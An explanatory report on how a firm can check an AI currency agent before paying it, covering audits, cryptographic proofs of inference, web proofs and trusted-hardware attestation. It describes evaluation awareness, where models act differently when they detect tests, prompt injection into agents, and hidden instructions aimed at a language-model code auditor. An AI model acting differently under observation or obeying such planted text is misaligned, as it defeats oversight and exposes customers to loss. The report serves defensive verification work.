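Anthropic and OpenAI both let auditors publish critical findings but can limit the evidence they publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a flaw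 that attackers could exploit, but anyone who relies on the system in the meantime is exposed without knowing it.

Access to private documents can change what outsiders learn. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An operator could likewise report a failure rate of 0.97 percent as "under one percent".

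### Objections and replies

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason not to fail clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, imposing standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. AIUC-1 auditors are barred from helping the client prepare for the audit, according to a vendor's listing on AWS. These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the client still pays the auditor. An insurer that had to cover the agent's failures would have a stronger reason to be strict.

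Independence can also fail without any payment. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, are too few, and have no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but not that it has authority Anthropic can't revoke. The AIUC-1 scheme has similar ties. Mindgard writes that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic and METR, among other places, and that a founder of Anthropic invested in AIUC. The firm should know this if the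 certified agent runs an Anthropic model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before anyone has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for audits of AI developers, but it matters much less for the currency agent, because a bank statement shows whether the euros arrived.

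Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought this might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Apollo says its work with OpenAI has shown that this awareness affects what models do. Auditors therefore read the model's reasoning and the logs of its real work as well as the test results. A simpler danger with a currency agent is that the operator recognises the auditor's orders and sends them to a better model. The auditor can guard against this by placing orders through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results with the logs.

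Updates to the agent are the hardest problem for a written report. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically if one stops being true, and they want automated monitoring between in-depth reviews. Quarterly red-teaming is too slow on its own, because an operator that edits its prompt every week makes about a dozen changes between tests. The operator could rerun a set of tests after each change, perhaps with a language model as the auditor, running inside protected hardware that keeps the operator's code private. The tests should include new cases each time, or the operator will end up tuning the agent to the old ones.

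### What to look for in a report on the currency agent

The currency agent's profile mentions only an audit of the model. Before giving that audit any weight, the firm should get the full report from the auditor, not from the agent, and check these points:

- **Version:** The report gives hashes of the prompt, tools and settings and names the exact model. The operator has signed a statement that this version will handle the order.
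- **Claim:** The auditor tested the delivery of euros to the right account, for orders of about $40,000.
- **Access:** The report lists what the auditor saw and what the operator refused to show.
- **Ordinary tests:** The report gives the number of independent tests, every failure and the upper bound. With 300 tests or fewer, the firm should assume that the failure rate could be 1 percent or more.
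- **Hostile tests:** The report describes what the testers could alter, how long they tried and every attack that worked. It also says whether code outside the model blocks payments to other accounts.
- **Independence:** The report names who chose and paid the auditor, and marks any redaction that affects the conclusions.
- **Expiry:** The end date hasn't passed, and the operator hasn't made any change that would end the result early.

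## Checking a cryptographic proof of the agent's computation

An audit report records which version of the agent the auditor tested, but only the operator's signed statement ties that version to the firm's order. A proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) can replace part of that statement with something the firm can check. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights and later supplies a file showing that those weights turned a given input into a given output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this property computational integrity and distinguishes it from data integrity, which means that a program fetched its data from the source it names. The currency agent needs both because it runs a model on exchange rates from the web.

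### From weights to proof

The party that runs the model is the prover, and the customer is the verifier. Systems differ in their details, but the one that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes has the usual stages:

1. Commit to the weights. The prover hashes them in small blocks, then hashes the hashes together until one value is left. This value, called a Merkle root, fixes every weight. The prover can later reveal one block and use a short chain of hashes to show that it belongs to the root.
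2. Turn the network into arithmetic over a finite field. The field here consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and results wrap around at *p* as hours do at twelve. Sable's *p* is 2,130,706,433. Language models normally compute with fractions, so somebody first has to build a version that uses only whole numbers.
3. Run it. The prover feeds the customer's input through this version, records every intermediate value and commits to the record, called the trace.
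4. Produce the proof. The prover hashes its commitments to get unpredictable numbers called challenges, and answers each one with values calculated from the trace. Every step of the network is an equation, and a trace that breaks one of them will almost certainly lead to a wrong answer.
5. Verify. The customer's computer recalculates the challenges and compares the answers with each other and with the commitments. It needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor (GPU).

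A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false claim. This chance has to be extremely small because the prover can keep retrying in private, altering the trace slightly and hashing it again to try to get easier challenges. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for each round of the proof, or about one in 10³¹. After a trillion attempts, a dishonest prover would still have only about one chance in 10¹⁹ of succeeding.

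A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, somebody who doesn't know the secret must be able to produce a convincing imitation of what the verifier sees. Sable's proofs don't meet this standard. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that keeps the weights secret.

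### Freivalds' test

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a prover says that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each of them 1,000 by 1,000. The direct method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries, or a billion in all. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the claim without calculating the product:

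1. Pick a random vector *r*, a column of 1,000 numbers, setting each to 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept the claim if the two resulting columns are equal.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. An honest prover always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r* whatever *r* is.

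A smaller case shows how the test can catch or miss an error. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover submits a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) and *Cr* is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the column of *C* that contains it is multiplied by zero.

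A wrong matrix survives a round at most half the time. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has at least one entry *d* that isn't zero. Once all the coins except the one that multiplies *d* have been tossed, the total for that row is either *s* or *s* + *d*, depending on the last coin. These can't both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error. After twenty independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the direct calculation. If the entries of *r* came from Sable's whole field instead of just 0 and 1, the chance of missing the error in a single round would be about one in two billion.

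The prover has to fix *C* before anyone picks *r*, because a prover that knew *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of *C*. This is why the challenges in a proof of inference come from a hash of the prover's commitments.

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to hold all three matrices. Sable and similar systems avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, which uses a series of short challenges to reduce a claim about a whole product to a claim about one random weighted sum of each matrix's entries. The prover then shows that these sums agree with its commitments, so the verifier does not need to read the weights.

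### Why rounding and exponentials cost more

Freivalds' shortcut works because matrix multiplication is linear, so one random combination can test a million results at once. Rounding and exponentials aren't linear, so the prover has to account for every result separately.

Suppose a model must divide 35 by 10 and round down. The prover can show that 35 = 3 × 10 + 5, so the answer is 3. But 35 = 2 × 10 + 15 is also true, and a dishonest prover could use it to pass off 2 as the answer. The prover must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 9. A finite field has no natural notion of "less than", so the prover usually does this with a lookup, which shows that the remainder appears in an agreed table.

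A prover can also cheat by exploiting the way numbers wrap around at *p*. In a field with *p* = 17, for example, 5 × 7 equals 1, because 35 is one more than 2 × 17. Sable prevents this with limits that keep both sides of every equation below *p*. In one of Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a forgery that exploited wrapping, but accepted the same forgery after Solberg removed one limit.

Softmax, the function that turns a model's attention scores into proportions, adds an especially large amount of work to the proof. Attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, and softmax needs an exponential for every pair. An input of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs, and one of 16,384 tokens has 134 million. A large model repeats the comparison many times in each of its layers. Each time, Sable needs a committed value, a lookup and two equations for every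 pair. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, the whole trace has about 600 billion committed values and requires 700 billion lookups.

### Proving times in late 2026

In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. Even so, a common view in late 2025 was that proofs were practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Some of this year's measurements help explain that view. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2 took an average of 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to produce a proof for a model of 7 billion parameters, but only 2.4 seconds to check it.

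Sable and FlashProve, both published in November 2026, handle much larger models on a single GPU. The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters |
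| Hardware for proving | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 398 seconds for 16,384 | About 59 seconds for one request of 1,024 tokens; 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one |
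| Proving compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

FlashProve's lead in model size is smaller than it looks, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, and the prover's work depends on the smaller number. The overheads aren't directly comparable either, because Solberg compares Sable with an engine that runs the same whole-number model, whereas the FlashProve figure is relative to fast serving software on eight H100s.

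For the $40,000 conversion, the expense and delay are small. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving and checking would take just under two minutes, which is acceptable for a transfer that may take an hour. FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

The firm is unlikely to receive such a proof this year. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

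Soundness also depends on the software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound. But Pogorelec writes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Even if the protocol is sound, a bug in the verifier could let a false proof through. As a precaution, the release includes a second, slower verifier written in Lean, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Sable and FlashProve both rely on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers, according to Razzaq. That would be useful given December's announcement of unnamed weaknesses in some current cryptography.

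### How much of the reply a proof covers

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't detect when an operator has cut a reply short. If the model writes "use venue A unless its rate falls below 0.89", the operator could drop everything after "venue A" and still have a valid proof. Sable covers all the generated tokens and the point where the reply ends. It also covers any random choices among likely words, using a number from the customer so that the operator can't keep trying until it gets an answer it likes.

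Both systems prove the computation of the whole-number version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick did so at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The two Qwen3 models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The effect on finished answers may therefore be small, but a single different token could still change a digit in a payment.

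The operator therefore has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or it may be unable to prove the replies it sends. An audit of the original model doesn't automatically apply to that version, so the auditor should test the whole-number version and confirm that the published commitment matches its weights. With Sable, anyone can check the commitment by recalculating the root from the public weights. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so the auditor would need the operator's cooperation. An ordinary hash of the model file wouldn't match either commitment, because the proof systems encode the weights before hashing them.

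*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes letting the operator run its normal model instead of the whole-number version. The operator commits to the trace, then proves randomly chosen parts of the computation to within a rounding tolerance. The chance of missing bad work follows the same formula as the chance of a clean run of audit tests. Twenty samples miss bad work about once in a million times if half the work is bad, but 82 percent of the time if only 1 percent is bad.

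Spot checks of this kind are good at catching the substitution of a cheaper model, because that makes nearly all of the work wrong. They are much less suitable for a payment instruction, where one altered digit can cause the whole loss. At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 percent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to whole layers and reaches a 70-billion-parameter model, but reports only one run at that size.

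### Proving only a rule or a formula

Often the proof needs to cover only the spending rule, not the whole model. A rule might require that the payment be at most $40,000, that the payee be on an approved list and that the rate be at least 0.891 euros to the dollar. Checking these conditions takes a few comparisons, whereas a language model performs billions of operations for each token.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Web 4.0* that a bot with fixed rules can also be formally verified, which proves that it will obey its specification on every possible input. They contrast this with a 13-billion-parameter language model, for which no such verification exists. Sable and FlashProve don't close this gap, because each of their proofs covers only one run.

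If the rule and its inputs are public, the firm can run the rule itself. A proof is useful when the operator wants to keep something secret. Suppose the currency agent sets its price with a private formula that depends on the market rate and the operator's stock of euros. The operator could commit to the formula and the stock, then prove in zero knowledge that the two give a quote of 0.897 when the market rate is 0.90. The firm would know that the operator hadn't made up a special price for it, but not whether the formula was fair.

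A small proof is enough when the rule itself limits the loss, as a minimum exchange rate does, but not when the firm relies on the agent's judgement, such as whether to convert today or wait until Friday. The wallet should also refuse any payment without a valid proof, because a hijacked agent could otherwise skip the rule.

### Proofs that data came from a website

An agent's record of a web page is weak evidence, because the agent could have written the page itself. TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, doesn't solve this problem. It assures the agent that the page came from the site, but the agent and the site share the keys that protect their messages. The agent could therefore use those keys to produce a convincing fake reply. Web proofs, often called zkTLS, prevent this by adding an independent party called a notary. In a common design they work as follows:

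1. The agent and the notary each hold part of the session's keys, so the agent can't forge a reply on its own.
2. The agent fetches the page. The notary takes part in the connection but sees only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation.
4. The agent reveals the part that matters, such as an exchange rate, and keeps its password hidden.
5. The firm checks the notary's signature, the name of the site and the time.

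Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) found in *VET Your Agent* that this method typically made calls to outside services take less than three times as long. For public data such as price feeds, they suggest a relay with less overhead that runs in trusted hardware. They combined both methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each portfolio decision.

Web proofs can also help identify the model. If the currency agent's operator rents its model, it doesn't have the weights and can't produce a proof of inference. But it can prove that the supplier's server returned a certain reply to a certain request, and this exchange would normally include the model's name. The work needed to produce the proof depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model. The firm then has to trust the supplier to run the model it names, as Grigor and colleagues also assume. That seems reasonable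 for one conversion, because the supplier has much less to gain from cheating the firm than the operator does.

The notary must be independent of the operator, since together they could forge any page. A web proof establishes only where the data came from. For example, Allen and colleagues explain that a proof can show that a report came from a weather site, but not that it is raining. An operator could also fetch several pages and use the one with the rate that suits it best. The firm can prevent this by specifying the page and the time of the quote in its order.

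### What a valid proof would leave open

Suppose the currency agent does run an open model, and its operator sends a valid Sable proof of the choice of venue along with a web proof of the exchange rate. The firm should first compare the commitment in the proof with the one that the auditor confirmed. If they differ, the proof is for a different model. If they match, the firm knows that the audited model ran, but not that it chose well. If the model fails on 1 percent of orders, the operator can still produce a valid proof for each of those orders.

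The firm should also ask for the model's full input and check that the prompt is the one the auditor examined. The proof is tied to one exact input, but that input may be false or hostile, and Song's protocol explicitly does not verify that what external tools return is true. A simple precaution against planted instructions is to have ordinary code extract the rate from the page, so that the model receives only a number.

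An agent may call its model several times, and a proof of the last call doesn't cover the earlier ones. If the model first summarised the available venues and then chose from the summary, the operator could have removed the best venue from the summary before the second call. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a whole run at once. For a coding assistant, generating the proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

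Even a proof of the whole run covers nothing after the model's output. If the model writes "send 36,000 euros to the firm's account", a separate program makes the payment, and the operator can change that program or ignore the output. Grigor and colleagues also note that whoever hosts an agent can withhold or delay its results.

The proof is even less useful in this deal because the currency agent wants the dollars before it chooses a venue, so the firm would receive the proof only after its money had gone. The firm could still use the proof in a dispute, or to decide whether to hire the agent again. To be protected before it pays, the firm would need an independent party to hold the dollars until the proof had passed. But a party that can wait for a proof can usually wait for the euros instead, which would protect the firm against theft as well. The proof would then mainly guard against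 substitution, and 6.4 cents of computing is a good price for avoiding a possible loss of $400.

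## Checking an attestation from trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can also give the firm evidence of which model handled its order, and it slows the model down far less than a cryptographic proof does. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from everyone with access to the machine, including its owner. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it loaded into the TEE. But the firm has to trust the chip's maker and the physical security of the machine.

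A TEE can cover more of the deal than a proof of inference can. If the currency agent's payment program runs in the same TEE as its model, and the keys to its account never leave that TEE, the operator can't ignore the model's output and send the money elsewhere. The operator can still switch the machine off or hold back messages.

### From measurement to connection

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer imitated in software. The procedure is much the same for all three:

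1. The operator starts the agent inside the TEE. The processor hashes the code as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement. The code then generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
2. The firm sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a report that covers the measurement, the firm's number, the TEE's public key and the version of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs its protections.
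4. The firm follows the certificates from the report's signature back to the chip maker and checks that the maker hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The firm checks that the firmware has no known flaws and that the operator didn't start the TEE in debug mode, which would let the owner look inside.
6. The firm compares the measurement with the value it expects.
7. The firm checks that the report covers its own number, and that the other end of its connection holds the private key that matches the public key in the report.

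As in the identity check, the fresh number stops the operator from reusing an old report, in this case one made before the operator altered the agent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the quality of the evidence depends on how up to date the list of expected values is. If the firm's list still includes a version that the operator withdrew because of a bug, that version will pass.

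Without the last step, an operator could keep an unmodified copy of the agent in a TEE to produce reports while another program transacted with the firm. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual defence, which ties the attestation to the encrypted web connection. It also includes the relying party's own checking program in the code that must be correct. A program that verifies the signature but doesn't compare the measurement would accept any code running on a genuine chip.

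The measurement normally covers only what the processor loaded at startup, but an agent reads much of what matters afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how a virtual machine can keep a log of hashes of the files it uses, protected so that it can't be edited without detection. The log has to cover libraries too, because a library installed after startup may change how the agent works without changing the hash of the agent's own program.

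Model weights also load after the start. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a TEE that hashes the weights once at startup, then ties that hash, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. The firm can trust the hash because it has already checked the code that computes it. The firm should insist that the evidence also cover the currency agent's prompt.

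An attestation also does not identify the operator or show what anyone has authorised the agent to do. A participant in Ethereum's developer forum proposed hashing the principal, the agent, the code measurement, the mandate and a fresh number together, so that a validator could vouch for all of them at once. Without such a link, an operator might combine a genuine mandate for one agent with a genuine attestation of another.

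### GPUs and overheads

Large language models run mainly on GPUs, so a protected CPU isn't enough. The machine's owner might read or change the model's data on an ordinary GPU. Imamura lists Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as GPUs that can work as part of a TEE. The firm needs evidence for both chips, and the measured code should send nothing to the GPU until it has checked the GPU's attestation.

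Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model in a TEE takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as running it without one, so a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take at most thirteen. This is a rough estimate for TEEs in general, and the slowdown for a particular model will depend on how much data moves between the processor and the GPU. Sable's proofs, by comparison, take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

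Grigor and colleagues ran the notary for their web proofs both as an ordinary program and inside a TEE, Intel's TDX. A session of 32 messages took 136 seconds without TDX and 152 seconds with it, an increase of about 12 percent. That increase falls within the estimated range, but it is only indirect evidence about GPUs because the notary doesn't run a language model.

### Why a matching hash can mean very little

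If the agent's code is public, the firm or someone it trusts can read it, build it and calculate the expected measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces exactly the same program. The currency agent's operator probably wants to keep its prompt and pricing code private. The firm then gets the expected measurement from the operator, and a match shows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", as Imamura puts it.

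The private code could contain the same preference for the operator's own trading venue, which a valid proof of inference can't rule out either. The measurement would match the value the operator supplied and every check would pass, but the firm would still lose $800.

A hash of private code is still useful for detecting changes. If a human auditor examined the agent and recorded its hash, the firm can check that the same version is handling its order. The firm then doesn't have to rely on the operator's signed statement about the version, which was the weak point of the written audit. But any change to the prompt changes the hash and invalidates the audit, and human auditors can hardly keep up with an operator that edits its prompt every week.

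### A language model as the auditor

Allen and colleagues describe a proposed remedy in which a language model audits the private code inside a TEE. The operator doesn't have to show the code to the firm, and the firm doesn't have to take the operator's word for what the code does. Imamura's version uses two certificates:

1. The operator loads its source code into a TEE that runs a public build program. The TEE signs a statement that source code with hash A produces a program with measurement B.
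2. The operator loads the same source code into a TEE that runs a public audit program. The TEE signs a statement that source code with hash A received a certain verdict under certain audit instructions.
3. The currency agent attests to the firm that it is running a program with measurement B.
4. The firm checks all three signatures and confirms that the hashes match. It then knows that the running program came from source code that received that verdict.

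The audit can also be a test of the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs a benchmark on a model inside a TEE and ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. A user can later get an attestation that links the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the reply.

Imamura's prototype does much less than the proposal describes. It runs an ordinary analysis program inside SGX to check a Python script for syntax errors and known security problems, without a language model. This shows that a TEE can produce the certificate, but not that the verdict deserves trust.

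*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested the verdicts of a language model that answered questions about the code behind 21 published computer science papers without revealing the code to the party asking. The model could answer only true, false, unsure or error, so forty answers carry at most 80 bits, too few to leak a 256-bit key. A full audit of one codebase took 20 to 85 minutes.

The auditor did well on an easy test. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly found every time that the code didn't implement the paper and hadn't produced its results. With the right papers, it gave five unexpected answers to the same two questions, and these seemed correct when Rowstron inspected the code. It also noticed that Rowstron's own draft described limits on the number of questions, though the software didn't yet have them. Catching that mismatch is closer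 to what the firm needs, since the currency agent's operator might also promise a limit that the agent's code lacks.

The answers to broader questions were less stable. Rowstron also asked how good the code was, whether it was complete and tested, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper shouldn't have affected these answers, because the code was the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. A firm that wants to know whether an agent is "well built" should therefore ask for several runs, but a narrower question would be better, such as whether any code path can pay an account not named in the order.

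Rowstron's experiment emulated a TEE because the computer had no suitable one, so it didn't test the hardware. The language model ran on its provider's servers, which let the provider see whatever code the auditor sent. Rowstron expects protected GPUs to remove this compromise by running a leading model inside a TEE, but the times and costs of doing so have yet to be measured.

None of the 21 codebases came from someone trying to fool the auditor, as a dishonest operator would. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 working attacks in real software projects, splitting each across several harmless-looking changes. Automated reviewers caught 50 to 60 percent of the attacks when they examined changes one at a time, but only 16 to 22 percent when they examined a long run of changes together. A TEE audit would examine the finished code instead of a series of changes, so its detection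 rate could be higher or lower. Even if it caught 60 percent of attacks, a determined operator would still have a good chance of getting one through.

The audit program has to be public so that the firm can tell what code its measurement corresponds to. This lets an operator run the program in private and rewrite the agent's code until a version with the hidden preference for the operator's own venue passes. Imamura warns that the operator can also run many official audits and show only the favourable ones. The firm can reduce this second problem by specifying the audit instructions itself and adding some secret questions. Allen and colleagues list resistance to code written to pass an audit as an open research question.

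A simpler trick is to hide an instruction to the auditor in a code comment. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of every file the auditor read, so the operator can't later deny what the files contained. The record would be useful in court, but the firm would already have paid. For now, a clean verdict from a model in a TEE is a reasonable way to cover small updates between human audits, but it is too weak to justify a $40,000 payment by itself.

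### When the model runs behind someone else's API

Many operators use a model that runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and send requests to it through an API. The operator can put its own prompt and payment code in a TEE, but that attestation doesn't cover the model. The provider would have to run its models in TEEs and pass attestations on to customers, and an operator can't make it do so.

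*VET Your Agent*, by Grigor and colleagues, proposes an identity document that lists each part of an agent and how to verify it. The entry for the model might give a provider's address and a notary's public key, and the entry for a price feed might specify a TEE. The hash of the document is the agent's identity. If the operator replaced the model or changed how the agent builds its requests, the hash would no longer match. The firm then checks a separate proof for each part, using whichever method suits that part.

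For calls to outside services, the document can specify a web proof or a TEE proxy. A TEE proxy is a relay in trusted hardware that forwards the request, receives the reply and signs a record of both. Grigor and colleagues timed the two methods with five models:

| | TEE proxy | Web proof |
|---|---|---|
| Added time, first message | 0 to 18 percent | 16 to 77 percent |
| Total time by the 32nd message | Not measured | 1.9 to 7.9 times a direct call |
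| Who could see the request | Anyone who breaks into the TEE | The notary sees only encrypted data |

The headline figure for web proofs, an overhead of less than three times, therefore holds for short conversations but not always for long ones. The slowdown grows because each request to the model repeats the whole conversation so far. It was worst for the fastest model, whose 32nd message took 5.9 seconds instead of 0.75. An agent can limit the growth by summarising old messages, but the firm would then have to trust the summary or check it too.

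The delay hardly matters for one currency conversion. In the paper's trading agent, a decision took 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy and 5.8 seconds with a web proof. The agent used the proxy for public market prices and the web proof for requests to the model, which contain the operator's access key and perhaps a private prompt. The currency agent could reasonably do the same.

With either method, the firm still has to trust the provider to run the model it names. VET also has no protection against replay, so an operator could present a genuine proof from last week. The firm can prevent this by giving the operator a fresh random number with the order and requiring it in the request to the model, because a record that contains the number can't be older than the order.

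### What attestation stopped in the Agent Trust Infrastructure experiments

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much checking the running agent adds to checking its identity. They simulated organisations whose agents handle student records and ran 14 kinds of attack against them. They ran each attack 75 times, trying five wordings three times each on five language models. They switched on the defences one after another, starting with keys and certificates. They then added a comparison of the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions, which they call attestation, and finally rules about what the agent may do.

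The table gives the percentage of trials in which the defences, or the model's own refusal, stopped the attack.

| Attack | Keys and certificates only | With attestation added |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 81 | 100 |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27 | 100 |
| Data contains hidden instructions (prompt injection) | 52 | 52 |
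| A request combines private data from two offices (collusion) | 23 | 29 |
| Someone resubmits an approved transaction | 17 | 15 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 13 | 16 |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 61 to 76 percent with attestation, and to 84 percent with the rules added. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points without an obvious cause as noise, so the small changes in the table are not evidence of an effect. Agents completed 92 percent of harmless tasks with the full set of defences and 91 percent with none, so the defences barely affected ordinary work.

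The model swap is closest to the firm's worry about substitution. The attackers replaced the approved model with an older one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the job it was given, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The identity checks passed because the agent's key and certificate hadn't changed, and only the comparison with the approved version caught the substitution.

Attestation had no effect on prompt injection because the attacked agent was still the approved one. Whether the attack succeeded depended entirely on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93 percent of the time. All five are old or small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these rates probably don't describe an agent built on a leading model of late 2026. Attestation should still make no difference for such an agent, because it only checks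 that the agent is the approved one.

The perfect scores need more caution because the experiment used no trusted hardware. Ordinary code running in the same process as the agent compared the names and hashes, with no signature involved. This took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the prompt hash. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the calling agent's host reports what it is running. The operator controls that host and, if dishonest, can report the approved model while running a cheaper one. The results therefore show how much an honest report of the agent's setup would help the firm. The TEE is meant to ensure that the report is honest even if the operator is dishonest.

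The simulation also checked only the agent that first received the request, not the agents it contacted later. If the currency agent passes the order to a second agent that picks the venue, the firm needs an attestation from both.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let somebody with physical access to a server defeat its TEE cheaply.

- **Battering RAM** worked on SGX and SEV-SNP in servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common. It exposed protected data on Intel machines and let a tampered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD machines. The attacker needed brief access to the server to fit a device that cost about $50.
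- **WireTap** extracted the key that signs SGX attestations, also from a server with DDR4 memory. It needed physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000.
- **TEE.fail** extended the threat to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Imamura notes that it can extract attestation keys from current platforms with equipment costing under $1,000. It also undermined Nvidia's protected GPUs, whose security depends partly on the processor beside them.

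Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That describes the products fairly, but it doesn't address the currency agent's case, where the person with physical access to the hardware may be the one the firm is trying to check.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a break-in at one TEE. Whoever holds it can sign a report containing any code's measurement and the firm's random number, without running that code. The certificates will lead back to the maker and the firmware will appear current. The firm can't detect the forgery from the report, and the maker can't revoke the key until it learns of the theft.

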